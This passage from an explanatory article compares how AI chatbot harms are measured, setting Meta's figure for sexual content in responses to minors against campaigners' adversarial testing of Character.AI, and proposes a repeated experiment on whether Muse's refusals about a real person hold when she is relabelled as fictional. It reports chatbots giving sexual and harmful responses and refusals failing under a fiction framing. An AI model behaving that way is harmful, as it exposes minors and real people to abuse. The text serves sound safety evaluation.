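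Two of the 2025 cases included figures. Meta estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, or one response in 5,000. The campaign groups found a harmful interaction on Character.AI every few minutes. The products and definitions of harm differed, but the figures could be this far apart even for a single product. Meta divided by all responses, most of them presumably to requests about things like homework or football, while the campaigners chose which characters to talk to and were looking for harm. Meta's figure measures how often users come across the content, and the campaigners' figure measures how quickly a determined tester can find it. Neither measures the share of harmful requests that succeed.

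Companies also change their products after an incident. Epic altered Vader within half an hour and Meta deleted bots before Reuters published, so later testers would have missed the original failures. A test that finds nothing today wouldn't show that the original reports were wrong.

Vanniall's single well-documented test shows that Muse's refusals about a real person could fail, but not how often. Measuring that would require a consenting volunteer and a fixed script. A tester could run the same conversation 100 times in each of three versions: with the volunteer under her own name, with a "fictional" copy of her, and with a wholly invented character. Comparing the first two would show how much protection depends on the label, and the third would provide the comparison with chatbots that all the reported cases lack.
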